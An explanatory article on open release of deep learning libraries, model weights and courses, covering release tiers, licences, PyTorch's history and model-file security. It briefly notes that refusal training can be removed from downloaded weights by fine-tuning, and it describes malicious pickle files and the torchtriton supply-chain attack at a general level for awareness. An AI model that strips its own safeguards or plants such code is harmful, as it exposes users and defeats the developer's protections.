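# Open sharing of deep learning libraries, pretrained models and course materials: access and dual-use risk

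## What deep learning researchers share, and what each release allows

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It underlies today's chatbots, machine translation and image recognition. For most of the field's recent history, researchers at universities and companies have posted software, trained networks, datasets and lecture courses online for free, and people in other countries have built on them without asking permission. Much of this material is dual use, meaning that it can be used for harm as well as good. Since 2019, developers, academics and governments have argued about how much of it should stay private.

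A neural network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. The input may be the pixels of a photograph or codes standing for the words of a sentence. The output may be the probability that the photograph shows a dog, or that a certain word comes next. In between, the network multiplies and adds, layer after layer, and the multipliers are its weights, also called parameters. They usually begin as random values. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures the error L in its answer, works out how L would change if each weight w moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

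w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Repeat this often enough, on enough examples, and the answers become good.

Those numbers hold what the network has learned. Training a large network takes a great deal of computing power, but copying the resulting file takes almost none. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the central fact about open models is that whoever downloads the weights has the model without needing the resources to develop it. Researchers have shared weights since the start of modern deep learning. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice to AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose weights circulated from 2012.

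### The parts of a release

Developers often publish some pieces of a project and keep the rest, so it helps to know what each piece is good for.

A paper describes an idea that a skilled reader can turn into a program, though papers leave out details and the program may perform worse than the original. Code released with the paper supplies many of those details, but someone who has only the code must still find data and pay for training. A library such as PyTorch is more general. It contains routines for building any network and automatically calculating the gradients (∂L/∂w), but no trained network. A course teaches people to use the other materials.

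Weights, by contrast, can be used immediately. With the weights and a short program to run them, a person can query the model, examine its internals, compress it, or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does). The weights reveal only fragments of the training data. Access to the data itself lets an outsider look for private records, copyrighted books or leaked exam questions, or train a quite different network. The training recipe covers how the developers filtered and ordered the data and which settings they used. With the code, data, recipe and enough computers, someone can build a close equivalent from scratch.

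Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the parts of a release by purpose: access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. Training data belongs to both of the last two groups. This overlap complicates publishing only the "safe" parts, because a competitor or a malicious group could reuse the material an auditor most wants.

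Few developers publish everything. The non-profit institute Ai2 comes close with its Olmo models. It has released the training corpus, the code, weights saved partway through training, and the logs, according to AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), an analysis supported by the chipmaker Nvidia. Partial disclosure is far more common. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published some of its later-stage training code but not the full pipeline, according to RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, and IBM describes its training methods in detail but doesn't release the code.

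### From fully closed to fully open

In a paper written at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Solaiman arranged release methods on a six-step scale. The examples are systems from 2018 to 2022, each shown as its developer first released it.

| Release method | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See chosen outputs, if the developer announces the system at all | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
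| Staged | Use the sizes or versions released so far | Whether and when the next stage follows | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into an app or website | Users, filters, the model itself | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from a program, sometimes fine-tune | The same, with limits on the rate of use | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, inspect and alter the weights | The licence and the first recipients | Meta's OPT-175B |
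| Fully open | Also study and repeat the training | The licence | BLOOM, by the BigScience community |

An API lets a program send requests to a model on the developer's computers. It gives researchers more access than a website does, and it can also reveal information the developer did not mean to share. Solaiman notes, for example, that the volunteer collective EleutherAI used OpenAI's API to determine the sizes of the GPT-3 models.

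A developer can also gate most of these methods by admitting only approved people. Gating works reasonably well on a hosted service, where the developer can revoke an account, but it is weak for downloads. An approved researcher can send the file to a colleague, and the developer will probably never know. Solaiman still considers gating a useful, though unreliable, barrier.

The paper found that developers had become more closed since GPT-2. Most language models with fewer than six billion parameters were relatively open, while most of the large companies' more powerful models were closed. This was broadly accurate in early 2023. By September 2026, 51% of the 96 models RedMonk tracked were open in some form, and some companies had changed direction more than once. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's weights, withheld GPT-3's, and published gpt-oss, a downloadable model, in 2025.

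### Why "open weights" is not "open source"

Open-source software comes with its source code, the text programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A model's weights are numbers set by training rather than written by programmers, and nobody can read them to find out why the model behaves as it does. A developer who releases weights under a licence that allows changes therefore lets others modify the model, but may not provide what they need to do it well.

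The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To allow this, the developer must supply the "preferred form" for making modifications. This includes the parameters and the complete code for preparing the data, training the system and running it. It also includes "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This information must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it, and must list where to get any data that is public or for sale. The developer may keep data private if it cannot be shared. The same conditions apply to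 anyone who releases only the weights and calls them open source.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports a trial in which volunteers applied the definition to existing models. Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok failed.

Critics attacked the definition from opposite directions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, called it "terrible" because training data is how a neural network gets programmed, so a definition that permits secret data permits secret source code. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, made a related complaint in Kühn's *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024), which judged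 the text useful as a set of recommendations but premature as a definition. Meta, by contrast, had promoted Llama as open source while withholding the training data and restricting use. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reported that Meta rejected the new definition and said that no single definition of open-source AI exists, a position that suited the company because its models had just failed to meet the new one.

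Schneier's objection is harder to answer. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who alter a trained model don't usually go back to the original data, and that its volunteers ranked the training and data-processing code as more important for this work. Whether that is right depends on the alteration. The weights and a few thousand letters are enough to start improving how a model drafts legal letters, but producing a version that was never trained on certain medical records requires retraining without them, and therefore knowing exactly what the rest of the data was. Many find the Initiative's practical argument stronger. It argues that privacy and copyright law often allow developers to train on data but forbid them to share it, so a rule requiring the release of all training data would confine open-source AI to a small niche and exclude most of medicine.

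Governments have since tried to avoid the dispute by using more precise labels. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers adopted a non-binding text that defines four tiers. "Weights available" means the weights can be downloaded under a licence that restricts their use. "Open weights" means the weights and the code to run them are released under a true open-source licence. "Open source AI" also requires the training code and the data, except where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. The top tier removes that exception. The Open Source Initiative, which helped draft the text, acknowledges that the data rule for "open source AI" is stricter than its own.

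Hardly any popular model reaches the upper two tiers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none ships the data recipe the 2024 definition asks for. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no motive to find this. The presentation is confusing, though, because the ten criteria printed beside the result are those of the older definition for software, which has no data requirement. The result also depends on which releases count as "notable", since the same report's introduction praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a model with its weights, data and training code. RedMonk found a similar pattern. Of the 40 models in its sample that were not closed, half were "open weights", half were "weights available", and none was open source by the G7's test. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because they do not compete with the leading models.

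### What licences forbid

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences come from ordinary software and do not restrict the purpose of use. Both require the recipient to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also expressly grants patent rights and requires the recipient to mark changed files. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, carries the MIT licence. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8 model under Apache 2.0 and, as RedMonk notes, released the much larger version under terms that restrict commercial use.

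Community licences, of which Meta's for Llama is the best known, are less permissive than they look. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the Llama licence restricts commercial use above certain numbers of users, prohibits using the model to train competing ones, and limits use in some places and for some purposes. These conditions mostly protect the developer's business, as do those of the Chinese company Moonshot, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Under the licence for Moonshot's 2025 model, Kimi K2, very large commercial users had to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a year later, any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use.

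Responsible-use licences try to prevent harm by restricting how a model may be used. The BigScience community wrote one for BLOOM that lists forbidden uses, such as spreading falsehoods to hurt people, and requires anyone who shares a modified version to include the list. Such a licence cannot meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the first freedom in that definition is use for any purpose. The Initiative thought that BLOOM and some other models would probably qualify if their legal terms changed.

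Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can probably enforce these bans to some extent against a large company, because the company's lawyers read licences, its products are public, and it has money to lose. Enforcement is harder against an anonymous user running the model offline, because the developer cannot see the breach and has nobody to sue. The legal basis is also uncertain. Most of these licences rest on copyright, and no settled law establishes that copyright covers weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data" with no copyrightable work in it. If courts agree, a developer may have to argue instead that the downloader accepted a contract.

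Dolan's foundation offers an alternative, OpenMDW, which grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together, so recipients don't need to know which ones apply. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 in May, and Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models, adopted it for several model families. The license removes legal doubt for users and places no limit on misuse. Its one contentious clause ends the rights of anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. Dolan (2026) submitted the license to the Open Source Initiative in August, in *For Approval*, and reviewers there disputed the drafting at length.

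### What a developer gives up

A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can quickly patch the model or switch it off, but it can do neither to copies on other people's machines. CSET writes that once opened, a model "cannot later be closed or effectively contained." Deleting the download page stops new downloads only from that page, and a corrected version helps only those who install it.

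The weights file also doesn't include the host's safeguards. A company running a model can screen each request and answer, keep logs, limit the rate of use and ban accounts, but it does this with separate programs on its own servers. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. That tendency is stored in the weights, but anyone who has them can try to remove it with further training.

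This permanence protects users. A scientist can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and a developer can't withdraw a model that someone else's product depends on. RedMonk goes further and doubts whether worries about risk still matter in practice, since software is always obtainable and can't be recalled. That argument holds for models already on the internet, but it is weak for unreleased ones, which their developers can still test or withhold. Because a release can't be undone, developers have reason to examine a model carefully first.

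### How much memory a model needs

Having the file is not quite the same as being able to run it. The weights must fit in a computer's memory, preferably in the fast memory of a graphics processor (GPU), and the sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory, which fits on an 80 GB data-centre GPU but not on an ordinary gaming card. At 4 bits, the same model needs 13.5 GB. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters according to the developer's page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026), needs 1,488 GB at 16 bits and 372 GB at 4 bits.

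Cutting the number of bits is called quantisation. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores one scale factor for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest step on that scale. If the steps in a block are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.034. Most such errors do little damage, but some weights matter more than others, and careful quantisers keep those at higher precision. Real files are therefore larger than the formula predicts. *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, by bartowski, a prolific volunteer who compresses models for home use, offers the 27-billion-parameter Qwen at 54.66 GB for the 16-bit version and 17.77 GB for the recommended 4-bit one. The quality labels are one experienced person's judgments, given without measurements, and range from "near perfect" at 6 bits through "good" at 4 to "very low quality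 but surprisingly usable" at 2.

Running the model takes some memory beyond the weights, for the text in progress and the software. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a hardware calculator, puts the total for the 4-bit version at about 17 GB with a fairly short text, which fits on a single 24 GB graphics card or an Apple computer with 24 GB of memory. If a model file is too big for the GPU, part of it can sit in the computer's main memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

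GLM-5.2 needs data-centre hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, it requires sixteen Nvidia H200 processors with 141 GB each, according to ApX's *GLM-5.2*. At 4 bits, the weights alone would fit on three, which hold a total of 423 GB, but a working system needs extra memory and operators usually rent these processors in servers of eight. The model uses only 40 billion of its parameters for any one piece of text, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next piece may use a different 40 billion.

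Moonshot's K3 is larger still, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Its download is 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, so most of the possible compression has already been done and very few people could run it at home. Most people would have to rent access, and when the weights came out in July 2026, Willison found seven providers already selling it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. Each host of an open model can decide which safeguards to run.

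## Shared software libraries, from Theano to PyTorch

Anyone who runs a downloaded model needs software that uses the model's weights to compute its output. Nearly all of that software is also free, and some of it is older than the models. Researchers shared libraries long before anyone argued about releasing weights.

### University code and company code

The early libraries came from academic groups. Torch appeared in 2002 at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, and later versions used Lua, a programming language few scientists knew. Developers at the University of Montreal began Theano in 2008, according to *A detailed comparative study of open source deep learning frameworks* (2019). Users wrote formulas in Python, which many scientists already used, and Theano translated them into fast code for an ordinary processor or a graphics card. *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016), the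 library's own paper, lists dozens of contributors from more than twenty institutions. Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley, specialised in images, and its users shared trained networks as well as code.

Companies then began releasing their own libraries. Google had built an internal system called DistBelief in 2011, but Dean and Monga (2015), in *TensorFlow*, wrote that its ties to Google's own computers made it "nearly impossible to share research code externally." They announced its replacement, TensorFlow, in November 2015 and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Facebook, now Meta, started PyTorch in 2016 and published it in January 2017. PyTorch descends from Torch, a university library, but uses Python instead of Lua. Theano's development ended in 2017, by which time Google and Facebook, two of the world's richest companies, were paying engineers to do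 the same job. In 2018 Google added a second library, JAX, which takes a numerical function written in Python and returns a function that computes its gradient.

### What a library does

Before these tools existed, a researcher with a new network design had to work out its gradients on paper, write fast code for them, and do both again whenever the design changed.

Deep learning libraries get their speed from graphics processors. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers X by a grid of weights W and adds a second list b, giving Z = WX + b. Each number in Z is a separate sum, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can compute many of them at once. Programming such a chip directly is slow, specialist work. With a library, a researcher can write the layer in one line, and the library does the arithmetic using routines that experts have already tuned, often ones supplied by Nvidia.

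The gradients come from automatic differentiation. Take a "network" with a single weight w, which predicts y by multiplying the input x by w. Its loss, the measure of error, is (wx − y)². Let w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5. The library computes the loss in small steps and keeps a record of each:

a = wx = 6
b = a − y = 1
L = b² = 1

It then goes through the record backwards, asking at each step how much the result changes when the input changes slightly. For the square, ∂L/∂b = 2b = 2. For the subtraction, ∂b/∂a = 1. For the multiplication, ∂a/∂w = x = 3. The chain rule of calculus says to multiply these together:

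∂L/∂w = 2 × 1 × 3 = 6

A quick check confirms it. Raising w from 2 to 2.001 raises the loss from 1 to about 1.006, six times as much as the change in w. Training therefore lowers w. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × 6 = 1.94, the prediction falls from 6 to 5.82, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.67. In PyTorch the whole gradient calculation takes three lines:

```
w = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
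loss = (w * 3 - 5) ** 2
loss.backward()        # w.grad is now 6
```

One backward pass computes the gradients for every weight in a model, using roughly as much computation as a few forward runs. Nudging each weight in turn and measuring the change in the loss would require 27 billion extra runs for a single training step in a model with 27 billion weights. Modern deep learning would be impractical without the backward pass, and libraries let people use it without knowing any calculus.

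These libraries also provide ready-made parts: common layers, loss functions, routines for updating weights and tools for feeding in data. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) builds a small but complete image classifier in about a dozen lines of code. Users can replace any component, which matters to people whose job is to invent new ones.

### Why researchers moved to PyTorch

In Theano, Caffe and the first version of TensorFlow, the user's program described the whole computation in advance as a graph of operations, which the library optimised before running any data through it. This helped save time and memory but made programs harder to write and debug. Printing an intermediate value before the run showed only a description of a node in the graph, because the value had not been computed yet. Errors often surfaced deep inside the library, far from the line that caused them. A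 network that had to loop once for each word in a sentence needed special looping operations, because Python's own loops ran while the graph was being built, before any sentence was supplied.

PyTorch instead carries out each operation as soon as Python reaches it and builds the graph as it goes, as in the example above. Loops, print statements and standard debugging tools work normally. Chainer, a Japanese library from 2015, had pioneered this approach, but Paszke and colleagues thought earlier libraries that worked this way had given up either speed or the convenience of a popular language.

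PyTorch's developers kept it fast partly by letting the main processor and the graphics processor work at the same time. The main processor runs the Python program and queues operations for the graphics processor to execute. In one test, executing the operations took about three times as long as queuing them, so Python, though slow, was rarely the bottleneck. On six standard models, PyTorch was either the fastest library at training or within 17% of the fastest. PyTorch's own developers ran these tests on a single workstation, but the result is plausible because most of the libraries called the same Nvidia routines for the heavy arithmetic.

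Researchers change their designs every day and run many versions only once, so an easier tool is worth losing up to 17% of the speed. By 2019, 296 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, mentioned PyTorch. TensorFlow made immediate execution its default that year, and PyTorch 2.0 added a compiler in 2023 that extracts an optimised graph from an ordinary program, so the two approaches have largely merged.

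In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) report that almost 70% of machine learning papers with public code use PyTorch. The figure comes from Papers with Code, a website that Meta owned. It doesn't cover papers without code or work inside companies, but PyTorch still had no close rival in research.

### From Meta to a foundation

Anyone could use and modify PyTorch from the start, but before 2022 only Meta employees could give final approval to changes in the official version. In September 2022 Meta handed the project to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2022) counted more than 2,400 contributors to PyTorch at the time. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the PyTorch Foundation's board. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, joined in October 2023. The board votes on money and strategy, while the existing maintainers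 still run the technical side.

Yue and Nagle studied every recorded code change to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023. After Meta gave up control, participation by other companies rose by about 25% and stayed up. Meta's rose at first and then fell, leaving only a small net gain. Nearly all the lasting increase came from chip makers. Firms that built products on PyTorch or rented out computers to run it contributed at about the same rate as before.

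Yue and Nagle explain this with the economic idea of hold-up. A chip maker spends money writing code that connects its chip to PyTorch, and that code is useless anywhere else. If Meta alone could drop support for the chip, it could make that investment worthless. An app developer risks less because it needs only commonly used commands, which are unlikely to change much. Sharing control of PyTorch therefore removed a risk that mattered mainly to chip makers.

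The explanation fits the pattern well, but there was only one handover, and some companies knew about it months ahead. Because it affected every contributor at once, Yue and Nagle had to compare contributors with one another and with those working on TensorFlow, which stayed under Google. Nagle's lab receives funding from the Linux Foundation, though the foundation had no role in the analysis.

Control of PyTorch was shared, but Meta's staff did most of the work, at least at first. Over the project's history up to 2024, they wrote 71% of the code changes, other companies 18%, and everyone else 11%. Before accepting a change, the project runs automated tests on many kinds of hardware. These tests cost more than $1.5 million a month, according to Luca Antiga, who chairs the project's technical council. Writing for the PyTorch Foundation (2026), Antiga said that Meta and Amazon paid the most,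 followed by Nvidia and AMD, and that the council wanted to spread the cost.

The PyTorch Foundation now hosts much of the software around open models. Its mid-2026 update, *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, lists six projects, including vLLM, which serves models to many users at once, and DeepSpeed, which spreads training over many processors. PyTorch received 4,415 code changes in the second quarter of 2026, and attendance at its annual conference has grown from about 300 people to more than 3,000.

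### Why companies gave the software away

Meta has been fairly frank about its motives. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2023, which VentureBeat reported, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier to bring outside inventions into Meta's products, and that engineers like to work on open systems, which helps with hiring. He added that Meta gives up little by releasing infrastructure because its advantage lies in its data and products. This is believable, since an executive talking to shareholders has reason to stress profit over generosity. A social network does not sell neural network software, so it loses no sales by giving the software away.

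*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) quotes Jeff Dean, who led Google's work on TensorFlow, as hoping that outsiders would adopt it and help to improve it, and lists recruitment among the other reported aims. Google also rents out computers, including chips of its own design, so it could gain customers as more people trained networks. Chip makers have a more direct interest in shared libraries, because a researcher whose PyTorch code won't run on an AMD chip is likely to buy from Nvidia. When AMD (2022) joined the PyTorch Foundation, its announcement tied the project to ROCm, the software that runs programs on AMD's graphics processors.

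According to earlier economic research summarised in *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation*, giving an invention away maximises its adoption. Wide adoption can bring the inventor improvements from users, more control over the technology's direction, and customers who find it hard to leave.

Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people behind AI software that companies had donated to the Linux Foundation about the reasons for the donations. All the respondents rated attracting new contributors as important, 88% rated wider adoption as important, and 63% rated influence over industry standards as important. The percentages are rough because the respondents represented only 16 of 43 projects, and the answers concern donations of software that was already public. Several respondents suspected that Meta had donated PyTorch to eliminate its rival,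 and one said the move "was actually made to destroy TensorFlow." These suspicions are informed gossip from people at other projects.

The promise of free labour was only partly fulfilled. One of Osborne's interviewees had rejected outside contributions as "not up to scratch", and another stressed the time it takes to train newcomers. Most of PyTorch's unaffiliated contributors submit one change and never return. Outsiders do supply many bug reports and requests. People with no identified company wrote 11% of the code changes but filed 32% of the reports, and there were nearly 21,000 of them. Meta probably gains even more from research done elsewhere, which comes in a form its engineers can run right away.

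### Code as part of the paper

In its 2015 announcement, reprinted in iClarified's *Google Open Sources Its 'TensorFlow' Machine Learning System*, Google looked forward to researchers exchanging ideas "through working code rather than just research papers." Common libraries made this much easier, because a PyTorch program will usually run on any machine with the right version installed, whereas code written for one laboratory's private system is nearly useless to outsiders.

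Conferences then began to expect researchers to share their code. In 2019 NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, asked authors to submit code and fill in a reproducibility checklist on details such as the settings they had tried, the number of runs behind each result and the computers they had used. Its organisers found code with about three quarters of the accepted papers, up from about half the year before. Authors may still answer "no" to the question about code and give a reason, and reviewers aren't supposed to reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to its contribution. Companies can therefore still publish papers about models they keep secret.

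When code is released, readers can settle some disputes quickly by looking up details that the paper left out. Running the code may still give a different result, because training starts from random numbers and small differences between library versions or chips can add up. Few universities can afford to repeat a run that took thousands of processors.

Papers with Code, the source of the 70% figure for PyTorch, developed alongside this norm. Two developers launched it in 2018 to link papers to their code and rank methods on standard tests, and Facebook (now Meta) took it over the following year. For many researchers it became the first place to look for an implementation. Meta closed it in July 2025 and sent visitors to the code-hosting site GitHub. The programs survived because they had always been stored elsewhere, but the live index and its rankings were gone. Researchers had come to rely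 on the site as a public resource, though Meta had no duty to keep it open.

### Files that run code

When most of a field uses the same tools, a flaw in one of them can affect all of its users. For years, PyTorch had a serious flaw in how it saved models, because it used pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects.

A pickle file is a small program that Python runs to rebuild a saved object. One type of instruction fetches a function by name, and another runs it on values stored in the file. The function might create an array and fill it with weights, but in a malicious file it can pass commands to the operating system. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file with a hidden command that tries to delete everything on the disk when the victim loads the model. A command could instead steal passwords, which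 the victim would be less likely to notice.

Hugging Face developed a replacement, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file contains a plain index giving the name, shape and position of each array, followed by raw numbers, with no instructions to run. The format joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2026. It can't protect users from separate program files downloaded with the weights, or from a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

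Adoption of safer alternatives to pickle files is well advanced but incomplete. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The problem is worse when older models are included. *PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of repositories containing pickle files were still rising. Repositories that offered both pickle and safe files accounted for 1.7 billion downloads a month, though many of those users may have taken only the safe file.

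It is harder to say how many of the pickle files are malicious. Hugging Face scans uploads, and had results for 8,859 of the files in Qin and colleagues' sample. It marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues treated all 21 as harmless when they scored the scanners, so these files should not be counted as attacks. The sample also covered only popular repositories, so it would probably miss new malicious uploads, which usually start with no downloads. The figures are therefore a much better measure of how many people are exposed than of how many are attacked.

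Defences against malicious model files can also block or wrongly flag harmless ones. A strict loader runs only functions on an approved list, and PyTorch made one its default in 2025. But harmless models sometimes need unusual functions, and the loader built for *PickleBall* refused 51 of 252 harmless models. A scanner inspects the file and leaves the decision to the user, which works only if the user believes the warnings. PickleScan, the tool Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless models (177 of 706), and people learn to ignore warnings when false alarms are this common. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, which follows what each instruction would do without running it, caught all 92 malicious files in a test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. They assembled the test set themselves, so attackers who know how the scanner works may do better against it.

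Attackers can also target the library itself. Over Christmas 2022, an attacker noticed that the experimental nightly version of PyTorch for Linux needed a component called torchtriton, which the project kept in its own download store. The attacker uploaded a different package under the same name to PyPI, the public store for Python software. The standard installer preferred the public copy, so people who installed the nightly version between 25 and 30 December received a program that could collect login keys and other files from their computers and send them to a stranger. The attack did not require breaking into Meta or finding an error in PyTorch's mathematics. The stable version, which most people used, was unaffected, and the maintainers renamed the component and reserved the new name on PyPI. The person responsible claimed to be doing security research. The foundation recently formed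 a PyTorch security working group, which spends part of its time on threats of this kind.

### Why the dual-use argument passed libraries by

PyTorch is highly dual-use because the same gradient routine can train a tumour detector, a spam filter or a network that selects targets for a drone. Yet serious proposals to restrict general-purpose libraries are hard to find. In January 2020 the US Commerce Department required export licences for software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, but not for general-purpose libraries.

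Restricting these libraries would achieve very little. The mathematics is in textbooks, millions of computers already hold copies that no one can withdraw, and there are several complete alternatives, including PaddlePaddle from the Chinese company Baidu. A government that lost access to PyTorch could have its engineers maintain an old version, but hospitals, small companies and students would find it harder to cope. A library also contains no trained network, so anyone who wants one that writes malware must still train it.

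Weights are different because that work is already done, and the developer holds the only copies before the first release. A regulator or a worried developer can therefore withhold them.

Libraries still add to the risk from model weights. vLLM could run Moonshot's huge K3 model the day it was published, and the tools that adapt a model to legal letters can also train away its refusals. But harmful and harmless users run the same code, and a library's developers cannot tell them apart when it runs on other people's computers.

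## Free courses, textbooks and notebooks

PyTorch calculates derivatives automatically, but its users still have to learn how to prepare data, choose a network and notice when training has gone wrong. Before 2011, most people who learned these skills did so at a university. That autumn Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, opened a machine learning course to anyone with an internet connection. *The Stanford online Machine Learning class*, a blog post from the first weeks, reported 87,000 registrations, and Ng's *Courses* page gives an eventual figure of over 100,000. In 2012 Ng and Daphne Koller founded Coursera, which hosts similar courses.

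### From videos to notebooks

Ng's course combined short videos with programming exercises. Learners wrote the main functions of each program in Octave, a free language for numerical work, and the staff supplied the rest. In *Experiment in learning* (2012), a programmer who completed the course complained that it was easy to finish an exercise without studying the supplied code, and worried that graduates would copy and paste it at work.

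Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto taught a Coursera course on neural networks in 2012. One lecture introduced RMSprop, a training method that never had a paper of its own, so researchers cite the lecture: Tieleman (2012), *Lecture 6.5‐rmsprop*. Ordinary training multiplies every gradient g by the same step size η. RMSprop also keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradients and divides by its square root:

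v ← 0.9v + 0.1g²
w ← w − η · g/√v

Weights with usually large gradients then take smaller steps, and those with tiny gradients take larger ones. The University of Toronto assigned the same videos to its own students, asking them to watch each lecture at home and come to class for discussion (*CSC321 Winter 2014*, 2014). Hinton later asked Coursera to drop the course because it was "seriously out of date", according to a statement reproduced by 52nlp, a Chinese blog on language technology, but he left the lectures on a university page.

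Stanford's CS231n, a course on neural networks for images that began in 2015, put its notes online along with assignments written as notebooks. A notebook is a document that combines explanation with code the reader can edit and run in a web browser. CS231n students had to write the backward pass by hand before they could use a library. The standard textbook of the time, *Deep Learning* (2016) by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, had no runnable code. Anyone could read it free online, but the contract with MIT Press ruled out a PDF. Every section of *Dive into Deep Learning*, written mainly by Amazon researchers, is a notebook, so readers can change the code under an equation and see what happens.

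Running notebooks still required a computer with the right software and preferably a GPU. Google's Colab, which opened to the public in 2017, runs them on Google's machines and includes free GPU access, though usage is time-limited and a GPU isn't always available.

The group fast.ai, founded by Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas, built its teaching around this format. It first offered its main course at the end of 2016, according to Machine Learning Mastery's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders (Review)*. Learners train a working network in the first lesson and learn the theory afterwards. *Practical Deep Learning*, the course's home page, lists a year of coding experience and high-school mathematics as prerequisites.

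### A first lesson, step by step

The 2022 edition of fast.ai's course opens with a program that distinguishes photos of birds from photos of forests. The learner opens the notebook *Is it a bird?* on Kaggle, a Google-owned site that provides free GPUs to people who verify a phone number. The first cells run three web searches for each subject, with up to 200 results per search, and save the pictures in two folders named "bird" and "forest". Another cell deletes files that did not download properly. The notebook then sets aside a random 20% of the photos for checking the model, squashes every picture to 192 by 192 pixels, and uses the folder names as labels, so nobody has to label the photos by hand.

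Training takes two lines:

```
learn = vision_learner(dls, resnet18, metrics=error_rate)
learn.fine_tune(3)
```

The first line downloads resnet18, a network with about 11.7 million weights already trained to sort photos into 1,000 categories. The fastai library replaces the final layer, which scored those categories, with a new one for the two subjects. The second line trains the new layer alone for one pass through the photos and then adjusts the whole network for three more. This takes under ten seconds on a GPU and a few minutes without one. The learner can then give the model a new photo and get the probability that it shows a bird, and the whole exercise is free.

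Howard usually sees 100% accuracy on the photos set aside, but the test is easy because birds and forests look very different and the test photos came from the same searches as the training photos. The model would also label a picture of a car as either "bird" or "forest". But a learner can make a different classifier in a few minutes by changing the search words, because most of the learning took place earlier, when somebody else trained resnet18.

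Notebooks go out of date faster than books because the libraries they depend on keep changing. In fast.ai's forum thread *Lesson 1 official topic*, one learner posted a repaired version of the bird notebook in November 2025. Another, an experienced programmer new to Python, got stuck on an error in the first lesson.

### Building a language model

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and taught CS231n, posts free videos in which he builds neural networks line by line from an empty file. His smallest example, *microgpt*, appeared in February 2026. It implements a complete GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of plain Python, including its own automatic differentiation.

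The program learns to generate names. It reads a list of real names one character at a time and, at each position, assigns a probability to each of 27 possibilities: the 26 letters and a marker for the end of the name. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next character. An untrained model assigns equal probabilities, so p = 1/27 and the loss is ln 27 ≈ 3.3. After about a minute of training on a laptop, the loss falls to around 2.37, which corresponds to a typical p of about 9%. At that loss, the model produces plausible new names, though it has only 4,192 weights.

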